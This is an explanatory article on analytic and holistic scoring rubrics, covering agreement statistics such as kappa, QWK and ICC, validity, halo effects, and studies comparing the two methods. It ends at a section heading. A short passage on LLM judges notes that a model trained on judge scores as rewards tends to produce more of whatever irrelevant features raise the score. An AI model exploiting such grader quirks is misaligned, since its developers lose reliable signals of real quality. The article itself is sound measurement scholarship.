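# Analytic and Holistic Scoring Rubrics: Reliability, Validity and Lessons for AI Graders

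## What are analytic and holistic rubrics, and what makes a score good?

A rubric is a written guide for scoring work that has no single right answer, such as an essay, a science project or a spoken presentation. James Popham, an education professor at UCLA, described its three parts in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997): criteria for judging the work, a description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy, which is either analytic or holistic. With an analytic rubric, the rater (the person or machine assigning the score) scores each criterion separately. With a holistic rubric, the rater weighs the criteria together and gives one overall score.

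### One paragraph, three scores

In 1998 the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey that tests samples of American schoolchildren, asked twelfth-graders whether they would register to vote. They had to explain their answer and persuade a friend who disagreed, most of them in 25 minutes. White and Venneman, in *NAEP Scoring of Twelfth-Grade Informative Writing*, print real answers at each level of quality. An invented one might run:

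> I think everyone should register. My uncle's town voted on a new library and it lost by six votes. He knows ten people who wanted it and stayed home. Now they drive twenty minutes to get a book. So maybe one vote dont matter but ten do, and you cant be one of the ten if your at home.

Here is how one rater might score it by each method.

| Method | What the rater decides | Result | Who combines the parts |
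|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic rubric, 1 to 4 on each criterion | Organisation 3, development 3, syntax 3, mechanics 2 | 11 out of 16 | A rule fixed in advance, here addition |
| Holistic rubric, six levels from "Unsatisfactory" to "Excellent" | Which level fits the whole paragraph | "Sufficient", the fourth level | The rater, mentally |
| Yes/no checklist | Takes a position: yes. Gives a reason: yes. Gives an example: yes. Answers the friend: yes. Has no spelling or punctuation errors: no | 4 out of 5 | A rule fixed in advance, here a count |

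The four criteria in the analytic row are the characteristics NAEP directed its scorers to consider, but it asked them for only a single score, on the six levels in the holistic row. They read each answer quickly and as a whole, aware of mistakes without dwelling on them. White and Venneman state the assumption behind this method, that every factor in writing is related to all the others and nobody can separate one from the rest. Analytic scoring depends on raters being able to separate them at least roughly. Raters may fail to do this because their score on one criterion can influence their score on the next (a halo effect). On the voting question, 32% of real answers were scored "Sufficient", 4% "Unsatisfactory" and 3% "Excellent".

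How a rubric combines scores can change which paragraph ranks first. Suppose a second student writes a tidy paragraph with no example and earns 3, 2, 3 and 4 on the same four criteria. The total is 12, one point more than the library paragraph, though many readers would still prefer the library paragraph. Stephen Wiseman, who ran an English examination for eleven-year-olds in Devon, complained in 1949 that when he marked essays analytically, the obvious best one often did not come out on top. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) quotes him as a self-confessed "general impressionist" who nevertheless thought analytic marks were better for teaching. A holistic rater avoids this problem by not adding up separate marks, but nobody else can see how each part contributed to the score.

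A checklist is the simplest analytic rubric. It gives the rater less to decide, but it also records less, because a weak example gets the same "yes" as an apt one.

In primary-trait scoring, whoever sets the task decides what a successful answer to it has to do, and the rater scores how well each answer does that. White and Venneman give the example of students asked whether they like adventure movies. A student who never discusses adventure movies scores low, however good the prose. The rater usually makes one main judgement and has little to combine, but somebody has to write a new guide for every task, which Becker (2010) considers the method's main drawback.

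These methods have often been used together or blended. In one writing assessment of nine-, thirteen- and seventeen-year-olds, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) scored essays holistically, by primary trait, and by checking whether particular content was present. According to *Issues in Large-Scale Writing Assessment* (Applebee, 2007), NAEP's main rubric moved over the years from holistic ratings to a separate primary-trait guide for each question, and then to one guide for each broad purpose of writing, a compromise called "focused holistic" scoring.

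The label "holistic" is imprecise for the same reason. Haswell and Elliot reserve it for a single mark on a whole essay where the final score comes from at least two independent readings, which excludes a lone teacher's overall grade. Within that definition, they distinguish pooled-rater from adjusted-rater scoring. In pooled-rater scoring, several readers with little or no training score each essay, and the examiners add or average the results however far apart they are. In adjusted-rater scoring, readers train on a scoring guide and sample essays, and a large gap between two scores triggers a further reading or a discussion. A claim that "holistic scoring is reliable" could therefore refer to an average of four untrained impressions or to the scores of two trained readers after any large disagreement has been resolved.

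### Why examiners wanted rubrics

The original complaint about essay tests was that grades depended too much on the grader. In *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study*, Huot dates this complaint to 1912, when Starch and Elliott declared essay tests unreliable. The College Board, which runs American college admission tests, gave up essay testing in 1941 under wartime pressure to test and admit students. Through the 1950s and 1960s, much testing of "writing" consisted of multiple-choice questions on grammar and usage.

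*Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level* (Huddleston, 1952) gave a reason to leave things that way. It concluded that measurable "ability to write" was no more than verbal ability. Essay questions, objective questions and paragraph-revision exercises all seemed to measure the same thing. If so, a cheaper test could already measure what essays did.

*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) showed how large the disagreement could be. The researchers, who worked at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 distinguished readers: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They set no common standard because they wanted to see how educated people differ when nobody controls the grading. There were nine possible grades. Every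 paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

With 53 readers, a few with unusual standards are enough to widen the range of grades on any paper, so the correlation between pairs of readers is a better measure of agreement. A correlation of 1 would mean that two readers' grades rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean that their grades were unrelated. The median was .31, which means that the grades of a typical pair of readers shared about a tenth of their variance. The freshmen varied widely in ability, so a shortage of clearly good and clearly bad papers cannot explain the low correlation.

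Diederich and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to five "schools of thought" using factor analysis, which looks for groups of readers whose grades move together. Haswell and Elliot list the researchers' names for these factors as ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. They also point to an appendix table in which the five factors correlate and a single general factor accounts for the overlap. Applebee notes that the "six-trait" analytic rubrics now common in American schools grew out of the five factors, while Haswell and Elliot read the general factor as empirical support for the single holistic score. Diederich himself later advised using the traits to bring raters to a common standard, then dropping them and keeping the total.

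More than half of the variability in the grades followed no pattern, and Diederich and colleagues attributed it to random error or to the tastes of individual readers. Giving every reader the same guide might reduce the effect of personal taste. Another remedy was to use more readers so that their differences would cancel out.

Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman, also of ETS, relied mostly on more readers for reliability in *The Measurement of Writing Ability* (1966). By Haswell and Elliot's account, they collected five essays from each student and had five readers score every essay quickly and as a whole on a three-level scale. They concluded that rapid holistic reading was reliable and, contrary to Huddleston's finding, that it added information objective tests did not supply. Huot calls the study a landmark because it set out the procedures that let independent raters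 agree. The study made quick holistic reading respectable, but its reliability came as much from the design as from the method. Each student's total combined 25 readings, so a school where one teacher reads one essay once cannot assume its scores are as reliable.

Quick reading also made very large examinations practical. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) examined a test in which about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay. A team of 145 readers read the essays in the following week, an average of more than 500 each even if every essay was read only once.

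English teachers welcomed the return of real writing to the tests, but Huot points out that no English or composition scholar played a major part in developing holistic scoring, and that measurement specialists built it to produce reliable scores, the same purpose multiple-choice tests served. Rexford Brown, who worked for NAEP, argued that a holistic session shows only that paper A ranks above paper B. In *What We Know Now and How We Could Know More*, he observes that the top papers might all be badly written and merely better than the rest, and that a student's scores of 5 in September and 6 in May can't be used to measure progress if the papers were read in separate sessions. In response, NAEP developed primary-trait scoring, so that a score would show whether the writer had done something specific.

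### Measuring agreement between raters

A reliable score is a consistent one. Moskal and Leydens (2000), in *Scoring Rubric Development*, distinguish inter-rater reliability, the consistency of scores between raters, from intra-rater reliability, the consistency of one rater's scores over time. A rater may score differently when tired or when they know that the answer comes from a failing student. Several statistics measure agreement between raters, and they can give very different results for the same scores.

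Percent agreement is the share of pieces to which two raters give the same score. It includes agreement by luck. Suppose two raters each pass 70 of 100 essays and agree on 80: they both pass 60, both fail 20, and split on the other 20. Had each passed 70% at random, they would both have passed 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the essays and both failed 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would have agreed on 58% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

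$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

The raters have covered about half the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose the raters each pass 90 of the 100 essays and again agree on 80. Chance agreement is now 82%, and kappa drops to about −0.11, because all 80 agreements are passes and the raters never failed the same essay. That disagreement matters, but each rater failed only 10 essays, so it helps to see the raw counts next to the kappa.

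On a longer scale, ordinary kappa has another defect. It treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 6. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) charges each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of one point costs 1 and a gap of five points costs 25:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap observed}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work. The "absolute agreement" version counts a constant difference between raters as error, and the "consistency" version ignores it, so a published ICC is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is.

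These choices matter most when raters differ in severity, which is a consistent tendency to score lower than a reference, such as another rater or the average of all raters. The opposite tendency is leniency. For example, if rater A gives five essays scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and rater B gives the same essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, rater B is more severe than rater A.

| Index | Value | What it misses |
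|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | How near the two scores are |
| Correlation | 1.00 | The constant one-point gap |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | The constant one-point gap |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.83 | Whether error comes from severity or from erratic scoring |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | How near the two scores are |
| QWK | 0.80 | That the raters never gave the same score |

Raters A and B correlate perfectly, but if the pass mark is 4, the third student passes with A and fails with B. A rater's severity doesn't matter for ranking students who all have the same rater, but it does harm when different raters score different students or when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off.

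QWK and the absolute-agreement ICC also depend on how much the essays vary in quality, which the table doesn't show. If A gives four essays of more similar quality 3, 3, 4 and 4, and B gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3, the gap is still exactly one point on every essay, but QWK falls from 0.80 to 0.33 and the ICC from 0.83 to 0.40. Comparing two rubrics by QWK or ICC is therefore only fair if the raters scored the same work, or at least work that varies equally.

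The .31 correlation that Diederich and colleagues found between readers is worse than it looks. Correlations aren't affected by how severely each reader grades, so the low figure reflects disagreement about which papers were better.

### Validity

Moskal and Leydens point out that a rubric may be so clear that every rater gives the same score, even though its criteria have little to do with the purpose of the test. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading and using a score as intended, so it depends on how the score is used. ETS, in its guidelines for open-response tests, also ties validity to the inferences people draw from scores.

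A construct is what a score should reflect, such as writing ability or mathematical reasoning. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, named two ways a score can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the score fails to cover important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct.

A task that Moskal and Leydens discuss illustrates both problems. One girl claims that the only numbers between 3.4 and 3.5 are 3.41, 3.42 and so on up to 3.49. Another girl says there are more. The student has to say who is right and explain why, and the teacher wants to learn how the student reasons. If the teacher scores only which girl the student picks, a guess is right half the time and the reasoning goes unscored, so the score underrepresents the construct. If the teacher marks the explanation down for spelling, poor spellers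 lose points for something irrelevant to reasoning about decimals. Two raters could agree almost perfectly under either scheme.

Multiple-choice tests of writing are the standard example of underrepresentation. Brown says that even the best of them test reading, proofreading, editing, logic and guessing, and that candidates need not write a word. Defenders answer that the scores are highly reliable and predict later performance well, and Applebee grants both points. Brown replies that the number of bathrooms in a family's home also correlates with writing ability. A measure that correlates with writing ability can be good enough for sorting applicants but still be a poor guide to what to teach.

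Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on how one defines the construct. When NAEP tried out writing tests on computers in 2002, computer skill accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, even after an adjustment for how well the students wrote on paper. Applebee cautions that the measure of computer skill also depended heavily on literacy, so the true figure may be smaller. Typing speed seems irrelevant if the test is meant to measure only how well children write, but the committees that planned the 2011 assessment decided that writing in the twenty-first century is writing on a computer, so they made word-processing skill part of what the test was meant to measure.

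### Language models as raters

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write text in response to requests. An LLM judge is an LLM used as a rater. It receives the task, the piece of work and usually a rubric, and it returns a score for each criterion, one overall score, or a choice between two pieces. Developers can also use the scores to train another model. That model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A score used this way is called a reward. An examiner's score normally comes after the essay is finished, but a reward changes what the model writes next, so an irrelevant feature that raises the score will tend to become more common.

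## Do graders agree more when they score criteria separately?

Raters agree only slightly more, if at all, with analytic scoring than with holistic scoring. In a large German comparison, raters agreed about as well on the total of all the criteria as on a holistic score, but less well on a single criterion. Training, example answers and the number of ratings used for each score probably matter more than the type of rubric, and most studies changed at least one of these along with the rubric.

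Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), the usual reference on this question. They concluded that a rubric can make scoring more reliable, especially if it is analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by example answers, rater training or both. A school that follows all of this advice and sees agreement rise won't know how much the analytic format contributed. Even with rubrics, most of the assessments in the review fell short of acceptable reliability, as Jönsson and Balan point out in *Analytic or Holistic* (2018).

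### Splitting up the work

Jönsson and Balan randomly assigned 24 Swedish teachers to two ways of grading four twelve-year-olds who were learning English. Each child had written four short pieces, including a biography, an argument about food waste and a text message. Thirteen teachers received one assignment at a time over a semester, graded each piece, and gave each child an overall grade at the end. The other eleven received all sixteen pieces at once and gave only the overall grades. Pairs of teachers in the piece-by-piece group gave a child the same overall grade 66% of the time (kappa .60), compared with 46% (kappa .41) in the all-at-once group.

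Jönsson and Balan use "analytic" to mean grading each assignment separately, and no teacher in their experiment scored criteria separately. Their result therefore supports breaking a large judgement into smaller ones, which is only part of what an analytic rubric does. The teachers who graded each assignment separately also had months to get to know the children's writing, and could consult their own four earlier grades when deciding the final one.

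The teachers in both groups mostly agreed about which children wrote better. The average rank correlation between two teachers was .97 in the piece-by-piece group and .94 in the other. If grades one step apart count as agreement, teachers agreed 94% of the time in the first group and 90% in the second. They differed mainly in where they drew the line between neighbouring grades. These differences still matter in Sweden, where grades decide who gets into upper-secondary school and university.

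The paper reports p < .001 for the difference in rank correlation, but this result warrants some caution because the test treats every pair of teachers as an independent observation, even though each teacher belongs to ten or more pairs. The paper also counts 91 pairs among thirteen teachers, who can form only 78. With so few teachers, one or two unusual graders could account for much of the difference.

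Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment, which randomly assigned 74 teachers of English or mathematics to the same two methods. The analytic group agreed more in both subjects, though the difference was statistically significant only in English. When explaining their overall grades, teachers in the analytic group were much more likely than the other group to refer to grade levels without naming any criteria, as one would expect if they were averaging the grades they had already given. Averaging can raise agreement even if teachers judge the work no better.

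### Single criteria and totals

Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, come much closer to testing two rubrics. They used short texts by 1,365 German eighth-graders on seven tasks, such as a newspaper report or a reply to a reader's letter complaining about rude teenagers on the bus. They randomly assigned raters to two groups of seven. One group answered yes or no to 14 criteria, including punctuation, paragraphing and whether the main arguments were present. The other scored the same texts on a five-level holistic scale adapted from NAEP's, and on separate scales for content, style and correctness that also treated the text as a whole. Training took about 80 hours for each scoring system.

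| Kind of score | Exact agreement | Chance-corrected agreement or reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no criterion | 83% | kappa .46 |
| Total of all 14 criteria | not reported | ICC .73 |
| One holistic score, five levels | 57% | ICC .69 |

*Medians across tasks, and for single criteria across criteria as well.*

The table supports different conclusions depending on which figures are compared. Exact agreement is much higher for the checklist, but raters agree by chance much more often with two options than with five. If a gap of one level counts as agreement, the holistic raters agreed on 97% of texts. Holistic scoring looks better when its ICC is compared with kappa for a single criterion, a reasonable comparison because the two indices are roughly comparable for yes/no scores. Agreement on the checklist total is about the same as on the holistic score, or very slightly higher.

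The right comparison depends on what the school or examiner will report. If a student's report says "paragraphing: no", the reliability of that one judgment matters, and reliability was poor for some criteria. Agreement on vocabulary was so low on every task that Schipolowski and Böhme dropped that criterion from their later analyses. Raters also matched their own earlier scores less closely on the criteria. When they rescored 30 texts per task at the end of the scoring period, their median consistency was .71 for the criteria and .84 for the holistic scales.

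If the report gives only a total, the two methods did about equally well, and the same was true of most subtotals. The sum of the language criteria gave .67, compared with .66 for the single whole-text scale for correctness, and the results for style and structure were similarly close. For content, however, one overall judgement (.71) did better than the sum of five yes/no answers (.60).

Raters can also agree on a broad score while interpreting the rubric statements under it differently. Claudia Harsch and Guido Martin found this in *Comparing Holistic and Analytic Scoring Methods* (2013), where raters of English essays by German pupils judged the individual statements in the rubric as well as giving broader scores.

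### Why a total is more reliable than its parts

Every criterion score contains some error. If a rater is a little generous about punctuation and a little harsh about paragraphing, the errors partly cancel in the total. How much the errors cancel depends on whether they are independent.

Suppose a rater scores $k$ criteria. The error on each has variance $s^2$, and the errors on any two criteria have correlation $r$. The variance of the summed error is $ks^2$ from the criteria themselves plus $k(k-1)rs^2$ from the way they vary together. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the error variance of the mean:

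$$\frac{s^2[1+(k-1)r]}{k}$$

With five criteria and independent errors, the error variance of the average is $0.2s^2$, four-fifths less than that of a single score. If the errors correlate at .5, it is $0.6s^2$, only two-fifths less. Adding more criteria can't reduce it below $rs^2$. At a correlation of .5, even the average of a hundred criteria has just over half the error variance of a single score.

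Errors correlate when something about the rater affects several scores at once, as when a severe rater tends to mark everything down. Adding a second rater helps because that rater's errors are usually separate from the first one's. If the two raters' errors are fully independent, averaging their scores on one criterion brings the error variance to $0.5s^2$, which is lower than the variance from averaging five criteria scored by one rater whose errors correlate at .5.

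The German totals had a reliability of .73. If the 14 criteria had each had a reliability of .46 and had all measured the same quality with independent errors, the total would have reached about .92. Part of the shortfall arises because the criteria measure different things, such as spelling and argument. Correlated errors probably explain some of the rest. The scoring rules created some of that correlation, because if a rater decided that a student had not understood the task, the student automatically got "no" on the other four content criteria. One disagreement between two raters could therefore become five.

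Holistic scores benefit from averaging too. In *Analytic Versus Holistic Scoring of Science Performance Tasks* (1998), Stephen Klein and colleagues compared the two methods on hands-on science tasks. Analytic scoring took much longer, but readers agreed more. Once the researchers averaged over all the questions in a task, however, a student's holistic score was just as reliable as the analytic one, so the extra time added little for someone who needs only a score for the whole task. A second reader for each answer was also not a cost-effective way to make task scores more reliable, so the theoretical gain from another rater may not justify the expense when a task already contains many questions.

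### Why the results conflict

Çetin (2011), in *Reliability of Raters for Writing Assessment*, got the opposite result from the Swedish experiments. He had 31 novice teachers of English in Istanbul score 344 student essays, with two ratings per essay. None of the teachers had training in scoring essays. Some used a rubric with eight criteria, each worth one to three points. The others gave a single score out of 24 and had no written rubric. The two raters' scores correlated at .78 when both scored holistically and at .68 when both used the rubric, even though each rubric score was the sum of eight ratings. The correlation was lowest, at .60, when one rater used each method.

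This is weak evidence for holistic scoring, though Çetin took it as support. The holistic pairs scored 64 essays and the analytic pairs scored a different 138. With samples of that size, a gap as large as the one between .78 and .68 would occur by chance about one time in five if the methods were equally reliable. The comparison also doesn't test holistic rubrics, because the holistic raters relied on personal impression. The low correlation in the mixed pairs is more useful in practice, since it means a programme will probably get less agreement if it lets each teacher choose a method than if all of them use the same one.

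In Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, the type of rubric made no significant difference. Two assessors read each undergraduate essay, using a holistic guide for 212 essays and an analytic guide for 62. Every assessor gave both a holistic and an analytic score, whichever guide they used. The two kinds of score did not differ significantly, and experienced assessors came closer to the final grade than less experienced ones.

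An assessor who has just given an essay 65 overall is unlikely to give it criterion scores that imply 50, so differences between the two scores are hard to find when the same person gives both. Similar scores also don't show that two assessors agree equally well under both methods. The result about assessors' experience is more informative, but it depends on how the university settles the final grade. If senior assessors have more say in that grade, their scores will match it more often for that reason alone.

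These studies conflict partly because each changed something besides the rubric:

| Study | Which method had more agreement | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Jönsson and Balan | Analytic | Teachers split the work by assignment, not by criterion, and had earlier grades to consult |
| Schipolowski and Böhme | Holistic against single criteria; nearly equal against the total | Holistic raters had example texts for every level; the groups had different trainers |
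| Çetin | Holistic, but the gap could be chance | Holistic raters had no written rubric; the essays were different |
| Chamberlain and colleagues | No clear difference | The same assessor gave both kinds of score |

The example texts in the German study may have helped the holistic raters a good deal. Examples, often called anchors or benchmarks, show raters what "level three" looks like, which a written description may not do. In *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds*, Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh had raters judge primary-school texts by comparing them with benchmark texts. Differences between raters accounted for less of the variation in these scores than in holistic or analytic scores. This suggests that the German raters who used the checklist might also have agreed more if they had been given examples.

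The effect of training is just as hard to separate from the effect of the rubric. *Alternative approaches to scoring* (Waltman, Kahn and Koency, 1998) compared two scoring methods on six middle-school science tasks, but the methods differed in both training and the format of the criteria, so either could explain any difference in the scores. The raters overwhelmingly preferred the more analytic format for information that would improve teaching, which is a good reason to use it even if agreement stays the same.

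When training and examples are the same for both kinds of score, the gap in agreement seems to be small. *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System* (Bang, 2013) examined more than 9,000 student papers, each read by two scorers. The scorers gave every paper one holistic score and six criterion scores. They studied anchor papers beforehand and recalibrated after meals and overnight breaks. Agreement was between 89% and 93% for both kinds of score, but this counts scores one point apart on a six-point scale as agreement, and two people picking scores at random would agree 44% of the time by that standard. Each scorer gave a paper all seven scores, so one score could influence another, as it could in the biosciences study.

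### Rubrics without enough training

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested whether a rubric would stop raters from paying too much attention to spelling and grammar. They wrote two essays on economic globalisation: a polished one that did not answer the question, and one that answered every part of it but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and sentence structure. More than 300 education and business students each graded one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with an analytic rubric that gave mechanics only 10 points. Many of the education students were already working as teachers.

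| Raters | Essay | Mean score, without and with rubric | Standard deviation, without and with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Polished, no answer | 79.6, then 68.0 | 10.5, then 15.1 |
| Education | Full answer, 20 errors | 72.8, then 58.5 | 10.0, then 15.0 |
| Business | Polished, no answer | 67.8, then 58.4 | 10.2, then 14.3 |
| Business | Full answer, 20 errors | 73.1, then 59.2 | 12.6, then 14.9 |

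The spread of scores widened in all four groups when raters used the rubric, although Rezaei and Lovorn had predicted it would narrow. The rubric also didn't help raters identify the better answer. Among education students, the polished essay's lead over the full answer grew from about 7 points to 9.5. Business students had scored the full answer 5 points higher without the rubric, but that lead almost disappeared when they used the rubric.

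Some raters don't seem to have applied the rubric as written. The polished essay cited no sources, but raters gave it an average of 8.7 out of 15 for citations, and at least one gave it 22.

Most of the raters had no training with this rubric, so the experiment is only weak evidence about what trained raters would do. Everyone also graded without the rubric first, so reading the essays a second time could have caused some of the change. Scores fell by 9 to 14 points on average, and there is more room to disagree around 60 than around 80. The essays were also extreme by design, since students who understand a subject usually write about it fairly well, though Rezaei and Lovorn point out that this is less true of students writing in a second language. Still, the experiment shows that giving people an analytic rubric is not enough to make them agree.

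Vermont had a similar result on a much larger scale. In the early 1990s it became the first American state to assess students partly on portfolios, collections of work from the school year. Teachers scored the portfolios on separate criteria. *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues, 1993) found that agreement was low on average in both writing and mathematics, though it varied by grade and by criterion. Rothman (1992) reported that the researchers, from the RAND Corporation, urged the state to publish only statewide results.

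The next year, reliability improved only in mathematics. Education Week (1993) gives coefficients of .72 to .79 for mathematics, but only .56 for fourth-grade writing and .63 for eighth-grade writing. These coefficients measure how similarly graders ranked the work, so they don't show whether some graders were harsher than others. Writing was also harder to score reliably in the 1992 trials of the New Standards Project, another attempt at large-scale performance assessment. CRESST (1993) found low reliability in reading and writing, while six of seven mathematics tasks reached or came close to an acceptable level. The scorers said that four days of training and scoring had left them overwhelmed.

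Vermont had no holistic group for comparison, so its results can't show that analytic scoring caused the disagreement. Portfolios are hard to score by any method, because one student may hand in a poem and another a book report. RAND's *The reliability of Vermont portfolio scores in the 1992-93 school year* (1994) recommended more conventional types of task and simpler rubrics, perhaps with a different one for each genre. Mathematics scoring improved after the first year, but Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993) note that the state had changed the programme in many ways by then, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change. Education Week (1995) reported that, after seven years of development and evaluation, the writing scores had only recently become reliable enough to report below the state level.

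## Do separate criterion scores measure separate things?

Criterion scores overlap much more than the headings on a rubric suggest. In the most careful study, four scores for a school essay seemed to reflect at most two distinguishable qualities. Some of the overlap comes from rater error, but some is real, because students who organise an essay well usually develop their ideas well too.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the problem in ratings of people in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 US Army aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at .58 with those for leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. Thorndike concluded that raters thought of a man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence every rating. He called this effect a halo.

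The figure for physique makes his case convincing, since few people would expect intelligence and physique to be that closely related. Essay rubrics rarely contain two criteria so unlikely to be related. Organisation and development probably are related, so a correlation of .5 or even .7 between their scores could be accurate.

### Why a high correlation proves little

Criterion scores can be similar because the qualities really overlap (true halo) or because of the rating process (illusory halo). Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, list three ways illusory halo can arise: a general impression affects every score, one conspicuous feature such as neat handwriting affects every score, or the rater doesn't fully grasp how two criteria differ.

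The observed correlation mixes the two kinds of halo. Suppose two criterion scores each have reliability $R$, the share of their variance that isn't error. The qualities themselves correlate at $\rho$, and the rater's errors on them correlate at $e$. If the errors are unrelated to the qualities, the observed correlation is

$$r = R\rho + (1-R)e$$

When two criterion scores each have a reliability of .5, qualities that correlate at .8 and errors that correlate at .4 give an observed correlation of .6. Qualities that correlate at .4 and errors that correlate at .8 give the same observed correlation, even though the rater in the second case has a much worse halo problem.

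In the first case, the observed correlation of .6 is also lower than the true correlation of .8, even though the errors push the scores together. Several studies had called this pattern "negative halo", as if raters exaggerated the differences between criteria. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed data from two of them and found support for the simpler explanation that inaccurate rating can hide ordinary halo.

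Correlations between criterion scores also respond only weakly to real differences in how strongly the qualities are correlated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) had people rate sets of videotaped performances. The true correlations between the qualities varied widely from set to set, but only extreme differences produced reliable differences in the correlations between ratings.

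By the early 1990s, some researchers doubted that halo statistics were worth computing. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, pointed out that the field had no agreed definition of halo. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, argued that every major part of the usual view was wrong or doubtful, including the beliefs that halo is common, inflates correlations and does harm. They proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

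Part of their case was that the indices can't separate true from illusory halo, and that less halo doesn't necessarily mean better ratings. In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to training against rating errors, training in accuracy, both or neither. Error training lowered halo but did not make ratings more accurate, and people who had both kinds of training were less accurate than those who had only accuracy training. Raters taught to avoid halo may spread out their scores even when a performance is uniformly good.

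Halo also doesn't seem to be a stable habit of particular raters. The laboratory study *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) found that a rater's halo on one occasion barely predicted it on another if the behaviour being rated had changed (the average stability was about .20). An examiner who dismisses a rater for high halo on one batch of essays may therefore be blaming the rater for an effect of the batch.

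Statistical correction has a similar problem. One proposal was to subtract the influence of a rater's overall evaluation from each specific rating. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* objected that this also removes true variance, because specific qualities ought to be related to overall performance. If good organisation makes an essay better, a correction that leaves organisation unrelated to overall quality has removed too much.

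The moratorium makes sense for studies that have only one rater's scores for each piece of work. Researchers can learn more by having a different rater score each criterion and measuring how much of the correlation between criterion scores remains.

### One criterion per rater

Emily Lai, Edward Wolfe and Daisy Vickers studied this question at the education company Pearson. They described the study in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (2012) and published it in a journal as *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (2015). Six groups of 40 raters scored the same 2,000 responses to a seventh-grade expository writing task. Four groups each scored one criterion: development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as spelling and grammar. The fifth group scored all four criteria, and the sixth gave one holistic score. All the scales ran from 0 to 3. Two raters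 from each group read every response, and the researchers added the two raters' scores together.

| Pair of criteria | Correlation, different raters | Correlation, same raters |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | .56 | .73 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 |
| Organisation and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 |
| Organisation and conventions | .52 | .65 |
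| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |

Every correlation was .12 to .17 higher when the same raters scored both criteria. The fifth group's development scores correlated more strongly with its own organisation scores (.73) than with the development scores from the group that judged only development (.61). For those two criteria, who gave the score mattered more than which criterion was being scored.

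Pearson did not assign raters to groups at random, and the groups differed in age. They were similar in gender, race and how often their raters agreed, so the age difference probably doesn't explain such a consistent gap. Scoring several criteria also seems to have made each score a little less reliable. Two raters' scores on the same criterion correlated at .47 to .55 in the single-criterion groups and at .39 to .49 in the group that scored all four.

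Random error lowers the correlations between scores from different raters, which can make the four criteria look more separate than they are. After allowing for this error, Lai and colleagues estimated correlations of .82 between development and organisation, .87 between development and voice, and .99 between organisation and voice. Voice and organisation were therefore almost statistically indistinguishable, even when different raters scored them. Conventions was somewhat more distinct, with correlations of .62 to .83.

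They therefore concluded that the scores could distinguish at most two qualities, conventions and everything else, and even those two correlated at .85. The study gives stronger evidence that the scores don't measure four usefully distinct qualities than that they measure exactly two. Some of the statistical comparisons favoured a four-factor model, while another found almost no difference between one factor and two. They chose two because the distinctions in the four-factor model meant little in practice. The study also used only one writing task, and a story or a lab report might separate the criteria better.

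One result doesn't fit the simple account of halo. Lai and colleagues fitted another model that divided each score into a part specific to the criterion, a part common to all scores from the same scoring arrangement, and random error. If the common part were one rater's halo, it should have been absent where different raters scored different criteria. But it was present in both arrangements, and the two common parts correlated at .91. The researchers found this odd and suggested that other aspects of an essay might affect raters even when they score only one criterion.

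The common part probably also includes general writing quality, which all the raters could see. That would explain why the same model estimated the correlation between development and conventions at −.11, while the other analysis estimated it at .62. The table's evidence that halo exists is therefore stronger than the model's evidence of its size.

### Scores at 9, 18 and 27

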